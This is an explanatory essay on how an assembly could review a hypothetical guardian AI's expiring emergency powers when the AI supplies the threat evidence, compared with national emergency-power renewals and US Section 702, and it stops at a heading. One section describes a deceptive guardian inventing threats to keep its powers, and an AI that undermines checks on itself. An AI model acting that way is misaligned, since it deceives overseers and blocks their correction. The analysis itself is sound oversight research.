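# Renewing a guardian AI's emergency powers when the AI supplies the threat assessment

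## What a guardian AI is and why its emergency powers would expire

A guardian AI is a hypothetical advanced AI that people would give special powers to protect humanity from catastrophic threats, such as an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI. The idea belongs to a small literature whose writers expect some technologies to become so destructive and so easy to obtain that ordinary governments could no longer police them. In several versions, the guardian's powers expire on a set date, though some allow renewal. Renewal requires someone to judge whether the danger remains, and the guardian, which monitors the danger all year, may be the only party with enough evidence to tell.

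### Goertzel's AI Nanny and its successors

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched a machine moderately more intelligent than people (he compares the gap to the one between people and apes) and connected to worldwide surveillance systems, online and off. It would command a very large force of robots and have access to buildings, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its makers would program its goals in advance and give it a strong inhibition against changing them. One goal requires it to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Another requires it to stop anyone from developing technology that threatens its pursuit of its other goals. Two softer restraints would make it reluctant to take actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and open to the suggestion that it has misread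 its instructions.

His argument has five premises: (1) nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; (2) that advance lets smaller and less capable groups do more and more damage; (3) people will become less and less able to monitor events and prevent disasters; (4) an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence; and (5) permanently restraining new technology is undesirable. The last premise, the only one about values, explains why the AI's role would be temporary, like that of a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up.

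The limit is odd, though, because control passes to a still more intelligent AI, not back to people. Goertzel admits that 200 years is an arbitrary number. If humanity solved its problems after 20 years, it would have to wait out the other 180, which he thinks tolerable. If it had not solved them after 200, it could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, possibly with a better condition for ceding control, devised by people or the nanny. He names nobody who would examine the case for a relaunch, and by then one machine would have controlled the world's surveillance for 200 years. Read literally, the mandate against threatening technologies makes this worse, because a rival AI that outsiders built to check the nanny's claims could well count as a threat to the nanny's other goals. The journal version of the idea, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*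 (Goertzel, 2012), even allows for a nanny that delays the Singularity forever.

Alexey Turchin argues in *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated manuscript from about 2018, that a superintelligent nanny would bring back every control problem its makers hoped to escape. He describes a weaker system instead, an "AI Police" that would watch research centres everywhere for forbidden AI work and would probably grow out of a nuclear power's intelligence service. He calls the plan dangerous and potentially immoral and does not recommend it, but two of his points bear on renewal. He says the system's strength would come from access to large amounts of data, not from intelligence. If so, a monopoly on the data would be enough to cause the trouble with a guardian's evidence, even without superhuman intelligence. Turchin also worries that such a centralised system might have a blind spot at its own centre, where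 a reviewer would most need to look.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong came closer to the idea of a renewable mandate. Below a post by Tom Davidson (2025), *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the commenter imagined a future AI model serving as a branch of a new world government, with a "sunset clause" and a term of office. When the term ended, humanity could re-evaluate the guardian, elect a different model or discontinue the system. The commenter had asked the chatbot Claude Sonnet 3.6 about the idea, and it answered that it would see itself as a temporary guardian and work to make itself unnecessary. This answer is limited as evidence because it comes from a candidate for the role, a problem that recurs throughout the subject.

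Tony Rost gives the most exact definition in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Rost's guardian is an AI far more capable than any human institution, and a constitution limits its authority to one domain, such as monitoring existential risks (risks to humanity's survival). Lower levels of government keep authority over everything else, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role, and the arrangement needs periodic reauthorization. Rost does not propose an implementation or claim that one is feasible.

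### Emergency powers, sunset clauses and renewal reviews

Emergency powers are extra powers that a government or other body receives because of a grave threat and must give up when the threat has passed. According to ICNL's *International Legal Framework Governing Public Health Emergencies*, Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets states suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The same document reports that the UN Human Rights Committee holds that such measures must be exceptional and temporary. In Democracy Reporting International's *Backgrounder* on Covid-19, Michael Meyer-Resende gives freedom of movement as an example of a right that states may restrict temporarily, and the prohibition of torture as one they may not.

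Calling emergency powers "temporary" has force only if the law sets an end date. Hungary declared a 15-day state of emergency on 11 March 2020, and within two weeks its parliament was considering a bill to extend it indefinitely. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe and European Commission vigilant about state of emergency* reports that Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, objected that the bill had no clear cut-off date, and that a European Commission spokesman declined to discuss the bill but said that emergency measures must by nature be temporary.

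A sunset clause ends a power on a set day unless someone acts to extend it. Its main effect is that those who want to keep the power must assemble a majority, whereas without the clause those who want to end it must do so. Legislatures have long used such clauses for taxes, surveillance laws and public agencies, and some scholars want them for AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies attach a sunset clause to AI systems that make decisions about people, evaluate each system after about three years, and consider abolishing it if the results are disappointing. A guardian AI would be harder to evaluate than a welfare or licensing system, because its results are disasters that did not happen, while evaluators of those systems can at least interview the people who were turned down.

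The renewal review is the examination held before the powers expire, and the reviewer is whoever decides whether to renew them: a legislature, a court, a panel or an electorate. If the reviewer does not renew the powers in time, they lapse. A law can also do without a reviewer, as Rome did when it limited a dictator to six months. The reviewer's main document is a threat assessment, a judgement of how likely and how severe a danger is, with the evidence for it. A self-supplied assessment is one that the holder of the powers writes. Outside evidence is evidence that others collect and analyse without relying on the power-holder's sensors, data or staff.

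### An example mandate

Suppose that a guardian AI may inspect, and halt work at, any laboratory able to make dangerous pathogens. This power lapses after one year unless an assembly votes to renew it, which it may do only if it finds that the emergency persists. The emergency is an exceptional risk that somebody will make and release such a pathogen. This guardian is far more limited than Goertzel's nanny. It covers one kind of danger, its term is short, and when the term ends, the work returns to human inspectors.

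Suppose also that, before they open the guardian's report, the members put the probability that the emergency persists at 30%. The number is a stipulation, with no data behind it. It means that in a hundred years like this one the emergency would still be running in thirty and would have ended in seventy. An assembly that renewed only when persistence was more likely than not would therefore let the power lapse if it heard nothing further, so any vote to renew has to come from new evidence. (Whether "more likely than not" is the right bar is a separate matter, because a mistaken lapse might cost many more lives than a needless year of inspections.)

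### How the guardian's report comes to settle the vote

The problem runs as follows.

1. The guardian's power ends on a fixed date unless the assembly renews it.
2. The assembly may renew it only if the danger persists.
3. Only the guardian can see whether the danger persists.
4. So the guardian's report is the only evidence on the point that the assembly has to decide.
5. So the assembly votes as the report indicates, and the review is a formality.

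The difficulty of renewal depends on whether anyone besides the guardian can see the danger. At first, others can, because laboratories employ people who talk to outsiders, suppliers know what they have sold, and governments have their own inspectors and spies. But over time the guardian could become almost the only source of information. Once it does the inspecting, a treasury has little reason to keep paying human inspectors, so each renewal might leave fewer people able to judge the next one.

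The guardian's success would make the danger even harder to see. The assembly would see a year without an outbreak whether the guardian had stopped every plot or there had been no plots. Rost argues more generally that a very capable agent may change events so much that nobody can easily work out what would have happened without it, and that it can anticipate and shape the measures its overseers use to judge it. Central banks are easier to check. They also know more than the legislators who oversee them, but inflation is public, and a legislature's own economists can tell whether a bank has met its target. Rost also argues that the ordinary checks on an expert body (openness, the duty to justify decisions and the threat of sanctions) can make up for one another's weaknesses only while the overseer can evaluate the body independently, and that they all weaken at once when it cannot.

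Some indirect evidence suggests that an assembly might defer to the AI's report when it votes. People who work with automated advice tend to follow it even when they should not, which is known as automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help. The trial was small, and because its figure is a share of errors, it does not show how often the clinicians deferred to the AI. But the clinicians were trained and could examine the scans themselves, whereas members of an assembly would have neither comparable training nor the evidence behind the report. They would keep the legal right to vote no, much like the right to override that the European Union's AI Act requires for human overseers of high-risk systems, but that right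 would not give them a reason to reject the report.

### Deceptive, alarmist and uncheckable sources

The guardian might report that there were eleven attempts to make a pandemic pathogen during the year, that it stopped all of them, and that the emergency persists. At least three quite different guardians could have sent that report.

A deceptive guardian has invented some of the eleven attempts because it wants to keep its powers, either for their own sake or to pursue some other goal. It may have behaved well until now. AI researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that appears to share its makers' goals while they are evaluating it and pursues different ones afterwards. A clean record over several reviews is therefore weaker reassurance than it would be for most human officials.

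An alarmist guardian believes its own report. The eleven incidents took place, but seven of them were vaccine projects with careless paperwork. The guardian classed them as attempts because its makers had trained it to treat a missed pathogen as far worse than a false alarm. Questions about its sincerity would not uncover the error, because it would answer them truthfully. The error is in where it draws the line between a suspicious project and a dangerous one.

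All eleven attempts that the uncheckable guardian describes are real, and its descriptions are correct, but its evidence consists of patterns across millions of purchases and messages that no human analyst can reconstruct. Rost distinguishes two possible reasons for this. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools may fix. It is incomprehensible when people could inspect all of it and still not follow it, and no tool will help with that. Even opaque reasoning can remain uninspected after a court case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. The program was a simple statistical model whose workings the developer kept as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using it with written warnings about its limits, and the workings stayed secret.

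The assembly could receive the same report from an alarmist guardian, a deceptive one, or an accurate one whose claims can't be checked, but the right response differs. If the guardian is alarmist, it would help to have independent experts reclassify the incidents in its files. If it is deceptive, this is useless because the files may be false, and the assembly needs evidence the guardian has never handled. If the guardian is accurate but its claims can't be checked, an assembly that rejects the report for lack of proof will be ignoring a true warning.

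Two terms from the study of government agencies help to distinguish these cases. Nicholas Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that legislatures and courts oversee agencies that know more than they do, which scholars call information asymmetry, and that may have drifted from the purpose the legislature gave them, which is preference divergence. Information asymmetry is present with all three guardians. Preference divergence is present in the deceptive guardian and arguably to a degree in the alarmist one. It is absent from the guardian that is accurate but uncheckable. Aligning the guardian, in the sense of giving it the right goals, would therefore not be enough to make the review work. The assembly would have to know that the guardian was aligned before it could simply believe its threat assessments.

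### What the reviewer has to do

The assembly's first task as reviewer is to set the terms of the emergency powers before the guardian receives them. The terms cover what counts as the emergency, how long the powers last, which findings would justify renewal, and what happens if no vote takes place. If the assembly waits until the first review to set them, it will already have the guardian's report and is likely to write a standard that fits it.

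The assembly gathers evidence throughout the year, especially from sources other than the guardian. It cannot wait until the expiry date, because setting up inspections and archives takes time, and a laboratory that the guardian closed in March may contain no evidence by December.

Next it tests the information it has, including the guardian's assessment. A reviewer can do useful testing without matching the guardian's expertise. Caputo notes that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot judge whether its decision was correct. Such a check might catch an alarmist guardian whose reasons do not support its labels, but a guardian skilled at deception would pass it.

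Finally, the assembly must decide by the expiry date whether to renew the power, even if doubts remain. If it does nothing, the power lapses.

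## What happened when governments supplied the evidence for renewing their own powers

Governments have often held emergency powers on the terms proposed for the guardian, and have themselves told the reviewer how serious the danger was. In the best-documented cases, the reviewer almost always granted the extension. When the powers ended, it was usually because the government had another law to replace them, had lost interest in them or had fallen from office.

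### El Salvador's thirty-day renewals

El Salvador's legislature votes every 30 days on whether to extend the country's state of emergency. According to AP (2026), gangs killed 62 people in a single day in 2022, and the Legislative Assembly suspended several constitutional rights at President Nayib Bukele's request. Police may now hold a suspect for 15 days before a hearing, instead of the usual 72 hours, and may intercept communications without a warrant. The constitution limits such a suspension to 30 days, but the assembly can extend it by a new decree if the circumstances that prompted it continue. Without a decree, the rights return automatically. Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026) quotes the constitutional article and a constitutional court ruling that nothing in it forbids repeated extensions.

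On 24 November 2026, El Salvador's assembly approved the 57th extension of the state of exception by 57 votes to one, with two members absent, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). As with earlier extensions, the ruling party had the request put to a vote without a committee stage. The assembly suspended freedom of association in 2022, but later decrees restored it, according to Infobae's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026). The right to a defence, the limit on detention and the privacy of communications remain suspended.

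In El Salvador, the evidence for renewing the state of exception comes from the people who use its powers. Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026) reports that in August the security minister, Héctor Gustavo Villatoro, told the cabinet that criminal groups were trying to regain territory. The cabinet then sent the assembly a renewal request that cited the government's own figures, a fall in homicides and 92,959 arrests. By November the decree cited government totals of more than 93,694 arrests, more than 12,500 convictions and more than 1,377 days without a homicide under Bukele, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026).

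Even so, a sceptical member could have used these figures to question the renewal. Convictions equal about 13% of arrests. The other detainees are not necessarily innocent, since many may still be awaiting trial, but Bukele himself has said that the authorities released 8,000 innocent people. The fall in arrests is more telling. By February 2026 the police had made about 91,300 arrests, an average of some 1,900 a month since March 2022. Over the next nine months they made roughly 270 a month. One would expect this if the emergency were ending, but also if the remaining gang members had become harder to find.

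The cabinet's description of the danger also changed as the killings fell. In 2022 it cited a massacre. By April 2026 the official homicide rate was 1.3 per 100,000 people, according to El Metropolitano Digital's *Asamblea aprueba la prórroga número 50 del régimen de excepción* (2026), and the cabinet was citing gang symbols on buildings, attempts to recruit teenagers and, in October, what it called isolated acts that reproduced gang practices. The constitutional test is whether the original circumstances continue, but the cabinet has in effect been considering whether gangs might come back. In August it argued that lifting the measure could undo the gains. On that reasoning any homicide count would favour renewal, since a low one shows that the powers work and a high one shows that the danger persists.

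In El Salvador, outsiders collect evidence about the harm done under the emergency powers. Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) cites a legal aid group, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, which counts at least 580 deaths in state custody and says that 94% of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member. But the assembly has no outside source comparable to the government on how many gang members are still at large or what they are planning.

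### The American president as his own reviewer

In the United States, the president both holds emergency powers and renews them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. As an outside check, the Act required Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, and it let Congress end one without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of unsigned action in 1983, so Congress now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency.

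Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the National Emergencies Act for the Senate after it had been in force for 46 years. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) calculated that Congress should have met more than 90 times to review emergencies. Before 2019, its members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president revoked that emergency before they could vote. By the time of her review, presidents had declared 79 emergencies, which had lasted almost a decade on average, and 43 were still in effect. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and it was last continued in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

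The president needs little evidence. The law never defines an emergency, so "it's an emergency if the president says it is," according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. The legal database CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the 2024 notice that continued the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reason given is that "the terrorist threat continues". Goitein recounts that presidents had by then used that emergency to call up reservists for the Iraq War and to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots. In January 2026 President Trump extended for a year, without explanation, the energy emergency he had declared on his first day back in office, according to Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*. Courts often decline to decide whether such an emergency is genuine because they consider the matter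 political.

Sometimes a government does not believe its own threat assessment. In 2015 President Obama declared the situation in Venezuela an "unusual and extraordinary threat" because the law on economic sanctions requires that finding. When Venezuela's president objected, a deputy national security adviser explained that the United States did not believe Venezuela posed a threat to its security, and that the phrase was part of the framework for such orders. Of the 79 emergencies, 72 existed solely or mainly to impose sanctions, so in most American emergencies the threat assessment is closer to a legal formality than to a factual judgment.

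One emergency, declared in 1995 over Iran, lapsed by accident. According to the Brennan Center's list, its extension ran out in January 2018 and the next notice came two months later. Presidents have continued it since, most recently in March 2026.

### Britain and France

The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 let British governments impose "control orders" on terrorism suspects, but they had to ask Parliament to renew it each year. Parliament did so every time until December 2011, when it repealed and replaced the Act. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) reports that 13 of the more than 600 MPs attended the first renewal debate, in 2006. In 2003 the House of Lords had debated whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, a power that later led to the Belmarsh case. Four Lords spoke, including the minister who had introduced the renewal order. Parliamentary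 procedure often limits such debates to an hour and a half.

Earlier British Acts had the words "Temporary Provisions" in their titles. *Emergency Legislation in the United Kingdom* (Mazarelo, 2010) lists their official reviews, including Lord Jellicoe's 1983 report on the 1976 Act and Viscount Colville's 1987 report on the 1984 Act. By the time Colville reported, Parliament had kept such temporary provisions in law for at least eleven years. Both reports are titled as reviews of the Act's "operation". A reviewer can carefully examine how a law operates, counting arrests and charges and proposing safeguards, without asking whether the country still needs it.

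France had a stronger check on paper. Under a 1955 law, the president and cabinet can declare a state of emergency for only 12 days, after which only a law passed by Parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, and Parliament extended it at least five times. The reasons changed with events. In November 2016 the government wanted the powers to protect rallies in the coming presidential election. Emmanuel Macron, who won that election, had said he would decide whether to seek an extension after the security services briefed him. On 24 May 2017, after a meeting about the Manchester Arena bombing, he announced that he would seek one. The state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new counter-terrorism law replaced it.

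French figures did allow some check on what the powers achieved. By late July 2016 the police had raided almost 3,600 homes, made more than 400 arrests and seized more than 500 weapons, 40 of them weapons of war. Four or five of the raids, or about one in 800, led to a terrorism-related judicial investigation. Critics took this as proof that the raids were aimed at the wrong people. A defender could reply that the raids disrupted plots too early to prosecute, and nobody outside the security services could refute that.

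During France's earlier state of emergency, which followed riots in 2005, 74 law professors and the Green party asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to rule that the emergency was no longer necessary. The court upheld the emergency, citing the conditions that had led to the riots, the speed with which they had spread and the possibility that they could recur. Almost any emergency would pass a test that includes the possibility of recurrence.

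### Egypt and Israel

Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981. Under Hosni Mubarak, the authorities extended it every three years, and later every two. Mubarak had promised to replace it with ordinary anti-terrorism legislation, but the authorities renewed it in 2006 after bombings in the resort of Dahab. It expired on 31 May 2012, the year after a revolution removed Mubarak. Ending emergency rule had been one of the revolution's main demands.

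Egypt's 2014 constitution tried to prevent another prolonged state of emergency by limiting each one to three months and allowing a single renewal, which needed a two-thirds majority. After bombings at two churches in April 2017, the government declared an emergency, renewed it once and then declared a new one when the renewal ran out. It repeated this until President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi lifted the emergency in October 2021. The limit on renewals did not prevent this because it did not apply to new declarations.

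Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. Since the 1990s the law has limited each declaration to one year, and the Knesset, the country's parliament, has renewed it every time, partly for reasons unrelated to security. Ministers used emergency regulations for ordinary government, and all 204 that they issued between 1974 and 1982 concerned labour disputes and the economy. Other laws came to depend on the emergency's existence. When a civil rights group challenged the emergency in court, the government said it intended to end that dependence before ending the emergency. In 2012 the High Court dismissed the petition, satisfied that this work was under way. The longer an emergency lasts, the more disruption ending it would cause, and avoiding that disruption becomes a reason for renewal that has nothing to do with the threat.

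| Power | Length of term | Who renewed | Who supplied the evidence | Renewals granted and refused | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, suspension of rights, from 2022 | 30 days | Legislative Assembly | Security minister and cabinet | 57 granted, none refused | In force until at least 26 December 2026 |
| United States, national emergencies, from 1976 | 1 year | The president | The president | Presidents still continued 43 of 79 in May 2024; Congress voted to end two | Presidents revoked some and let others expire |
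| United Kingdom, Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 | 1 year | Parliament | Government ministers | Granted every year, none refused | Parliament replaced it in December 2011 |
| France, state of emergency, 2015–2017 | 12 days, then periods set by each law | Parliament | Government and security services | At least 5 granted, none refused | A new counter-terrorism law replaced it |
| Egypt, 1981–2012 | 3 years, later 2 | Parliament, at the government's request | The government | All granted | Expired after a revolution |
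| Egypt, 2017–2021 | 3 months | President and parliament | The government | One renewal at a time, then a fresh declaration | The president lifted it |
| Israel, from 1948 | No limit at first; 1 year since the 1990s | Knesset | The government | All granted | Still in force |
| Canada, investigative powers, 2001–2007 | About 5 years | Both houses of Parliament | The government | None granted, 1 refused | Lapsed on 1 March 2007 |

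### Signs that a review has become a formality

Attendance and speaking time are the easiest things to measure, and the British figures are striking. But they are weak evidence on their own, because members also stay away from debates about laws that everyone rightly supports. Mazarelo similarly argues that the number of amendments Parliament makes to a bill is a poor guide to how well it scrutinised the bill, since a government with a large majority can defeat amendments whether or not it has considered their merits.

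Comparing each year's case with the last is more informative. An American notice that gives the same one-line reason every September contains nothing a reviewer could weigh. The Salvadoran decrees contain more, since each describes recent arrests and new methods of recruitment, but fresh evidence is not enough, because a large police force with extra powers will arrest somebody every month. The assembly cannot tell from new incidents whether the emergency continues unless it has some idea of what the figures would look like if it were over.

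A reviewer's instructions can also determine the result. If a government asks a reviewer to accept that a law is needed and to report on how it is working, the reviewer cannot conclude that the danger has passed, however independent and thorough the report. The danger under review can also change without anyone saying so, as when the justification for El Salvador's emergency moved from mass killings to the risk that gangs might regroup. In the United States, Congress skipped its six-monthly review meetings for decades. Goitein also found that the executive had apparently stopped sending Congress the required spending reports more than twenty years earlier, except for emergencies that rest solely on the main sanctions law.

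Critics most often mention that no renewal was ever refused. A careless assembly would approve 57 renewals in a row, but so would a careful one that faced 57 months of real danger. The record becomes suspicious when the reasons also shift, nobody names a condition for ending the powers, and the vote barely changes even as the homicide rate falls sharply. The Salvadoran extensions of February, March and November 2026 all passed by 57 votes to one.

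### Other explanations for the record

The threats may simply have lasted. Gangs had terrorised El Salvador for more than three decades, and the authorities said the gangs operated in 90% of its territory. Christian Guevara, the leader of the ruling party's deputies, argued in February 2026 that the gangs were weakened but still existed, and could return more aggressive than before. He may be right. Terrorism in France did not end with the Paris attacks. Legislatures may have been right to renew the powers in these cases, and the complaint is only that they would have done the same if the danger had passed.

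Legislators and voters may also have wanted the powers for their own sake. Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that a deputy cited a poll in which 95% of respondents backed the government's security policies. Such a poll largely explains the votes, but it is little evidence of whether the emergency continues. In the United States, the Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests that Congress may have been content for some emergencies to last 40 years, in which case it would be more honest to turn them into ordinary delegated powers. This fits the sanctions cases well, but it fits emergencies about hidden dangers less well, because the legislature's contentment then depends on what the government has told it.

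Fear of blame also pushes members towards renewal. If they let a power lapse and an attack follows, everyone can point to their vote. If they renew a power that nobody needs, the police may hold people without good reason, but no single event exposes the mistake. Suppose that a member expects fifty times as much blame for a lapse that goes wrong as for a needless renewal, and that *p* is the probability that the danger persists. The member minimises expected blame by voting to renew whenever 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. The fifty is invented, but the effect does not depend on the exact number. In the example mandate the members start at 30%, so a member with these incentives would choose renewal before opening the guardian's report, and the guardian would not have to deceive anyone. A low bar may also be right for the public if a lapse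 could lead to many deaths, but this member sets the bar to protect a career, so it would match the public's interest only by chance.

Legislators seldom admit to voting out of fear of blame, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Guevara appealed to that fear when he warned about what would return after a lapse. The two deputies of the opposition party Arena missed the votes in both February and November 2026, which spared them from going on record, although they may have had other reasons. The fear can also rest on a mistaken idea of what a lapse would do. The criminologist Misael Rivas told Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026) that if the Salvadoran regime ended, the detainees would remain in the judicial process and would not automatically go free. If he is right, a lapse would do less immediate harm than voters who picture the prisons emptying would expect.

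Finally, many emergencies have been short, but people study the notorious ones. From 1689, the British Parliament passed a series of Acts that suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. All had expiry dates, and up to 1777 they lasted five months on average. Egypt's emergency of August 2013 was over by November. The American figures are a fairer sample than any list of scandals because they cover every declaration under one law. Of those 79 declarations, 36 had ended by May 2024. Goitein found that, outside the sanctions cases, presidents usually revoked emergencies or let them expire once the threat had passed.

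That last finding is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the record, but it may depend on how visible the danger was. The emergencies that presidents gave up include the ones for swine flu and Covid-19, where anyone could see whether the danger had passed. Presidents have kept emergencies going over terrorism and relations with Cuba, where the public cannot easily see when the danger is over. Prospect's article also suggests that extensions are more likely when the enemy is invisible. There are only a handful of these cases, and epidemics subside in a way that terrorism may not, so the pattern could reflect the dangers themselves and not the evidence about them. But if visibility matters, the guardian's emergency resembles the ones that lasted, because an assembly cannot see for itself whether somebody is building a pathogen.

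### What the refusals had in common

Legislatures voted against a government's emergency powers in three of these cases. In Canada, an anti-terrorism law of December 2001 gave the authorities new investigative powers that would expire early in 2007 unless both houses of Parliament extended them. The Conservative government proposed extending them for three more years. The other parties, including the Liberals, who had been in office when the law passed, defeated the motion on 27 February 2007. The powers ended two days later.

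The other two refusals came from the United States Congress. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. The evidence in that dispute was public. Goitein's *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (2022) cites the government's own figures showing that illegal crossings fell from 1.64 million in 2000 to 303,916 in 2017, the lowest in 40 years, and were still close to that level in 2018. Trump had also said, "I didn't need to do this." In 2023 Congress voted to end the Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden, who had already promised to end it in May, signed the bill.

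In all three cases the government could not count on the votes. Canada's Conservatives had no majority, and enough members of Trump's party in Congress broke with him to pass the resolutions, though too few to override his vetoes. Bukele and Mubarak could count on the votes. When a parliamentary majority refuses its own government's request on national security, it comes close to declaring no confidence in that government. That is a lot to expect from a review held every 30 days or every year.

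Public evidence was available in the two American cases and may have helped. The border figures were useful because officials had been collecting them for other purposes for decades before the emergency. But Canada's Parliament refused renewal without any comparable figures on terrorism, so a reviewer can evidently say no to a government that knows more than it does. Parliament did need a rule under which the power ended if the renewal motion failed. The American Congress also voted against the border emergency in 2019, but the emergency continued because the law let the president's veto stand unless two-thirds of each house voted to override it.

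Under the example mandate, as under the Canadian rule, the guardian's power would lapse unless the assembly voted to renew it. As long as the guardian had no part in their election, the assembly's members would be freer than most of the legislators described here, because they would not be voting on a request from their own party's leaders. But if the guardian were the only party that inspected laboratories, they would be worse informed than any of those legislators, who have sources the assembly would lack. Salvadoran deputies can read the work of journalists and legal aid groups, American senators had decades of border statistics, and even a minister's intelligence briefing comes from an organisation with thousands of employees, some of whom talk to outsiders.

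## A recent renewal dispute: Section 702 surveillance in the United States, 2026

In June 2026 the United States Congress let one of the country's main surveillance powers, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), expire, although the director of the CIA had called it indispensable. Section 702 is a standing power with an expiry date, and unlike an emergency power, it can be extended without Congress finding that any particular danger persists. But the agencies that use it hold most of the information about how they use it and what it achieves, much as a guardian AI would.

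### What Section 702 permits

FISA normally requires American officials to persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that a target is probably a foreign power or its agent before they intercept the target's communications for foreign intelligence. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes that requirement for foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead send the court a certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect. Once the court approves the certification, the government can, for up to a year, order phone and internet companies to hand over communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant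 dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches. By the FBI's count, they fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, when Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. They then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase. In testimony in January, Goitein (2026) argued that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

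The court examined the agencies' procedures every year, and Congress decided every few years whether to renew Section 702. Congress last renewed it in 2024, for two years. According to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 147 House Democrats, or 71% of them, voted for that renewal.

The government's main argument for renewal is that the power is useful. Officials say that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on it, and the White House has argued that military operations especially need it. *Section 702*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, also defends the searches. It argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and the surveillance court has accepted this view of the searches four times.

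Few people in Congress object to spying on foreign agents abroad, and the 60% figure may be accurate. But outsiders cannot check it, and intelligence agencies write the brief. The figure also measures how often the agencies use the material, not how often it was the only way to get the information.

### A secret ruling and a public fact sheet

On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection and, in the same classified opinion, criticised how the agencies searched the results. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises reporting on the opinion by Wired and The New York Times. Analysts had been using filters that let them reach Americans' messages without the sign-off, written justification and records that the law has required since 2024. The court reasoned that narrowing the results to one American's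 messages amounted to searching for that person, and it ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters.

Eight days later the government issued a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance in its searches of Americans at 98.9%. Wired found no mention of the court's criticism in any of the seven fact sheets issued that month. The 98.9% figure may well be right, since the Justice Department's inspector general had found 98.6% compliance for the year to April 2025. But auditors can check only the searches they know about, so the figure would leave out any cases in which analysts reached Americans' messages through a filter that nobody recorded as a search.

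The administration told Congress in March that the court had renewed the certifications, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), but the Justice Department did not deliver the opinion until April. The public learned of the criticism from The New York Times on 9 April.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told colleagues on 15 April that the court had found "major compliance problems". His past warnings give some reason to take him seriously. In 2013 he tried to get the then intelligence director to admit to the bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, months before Edward Snowden revealed it. This year he was also warning about a different classified matter, and Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) notes that some reporters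 confused the two.

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the committee, rejected Wyden's account. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026) reports that Cotton accused Wyden on the Senate floor of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public". Voters could not tell which senator was right because the opinion that would have settled the matter was secret.

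### Short extensions and a lapse

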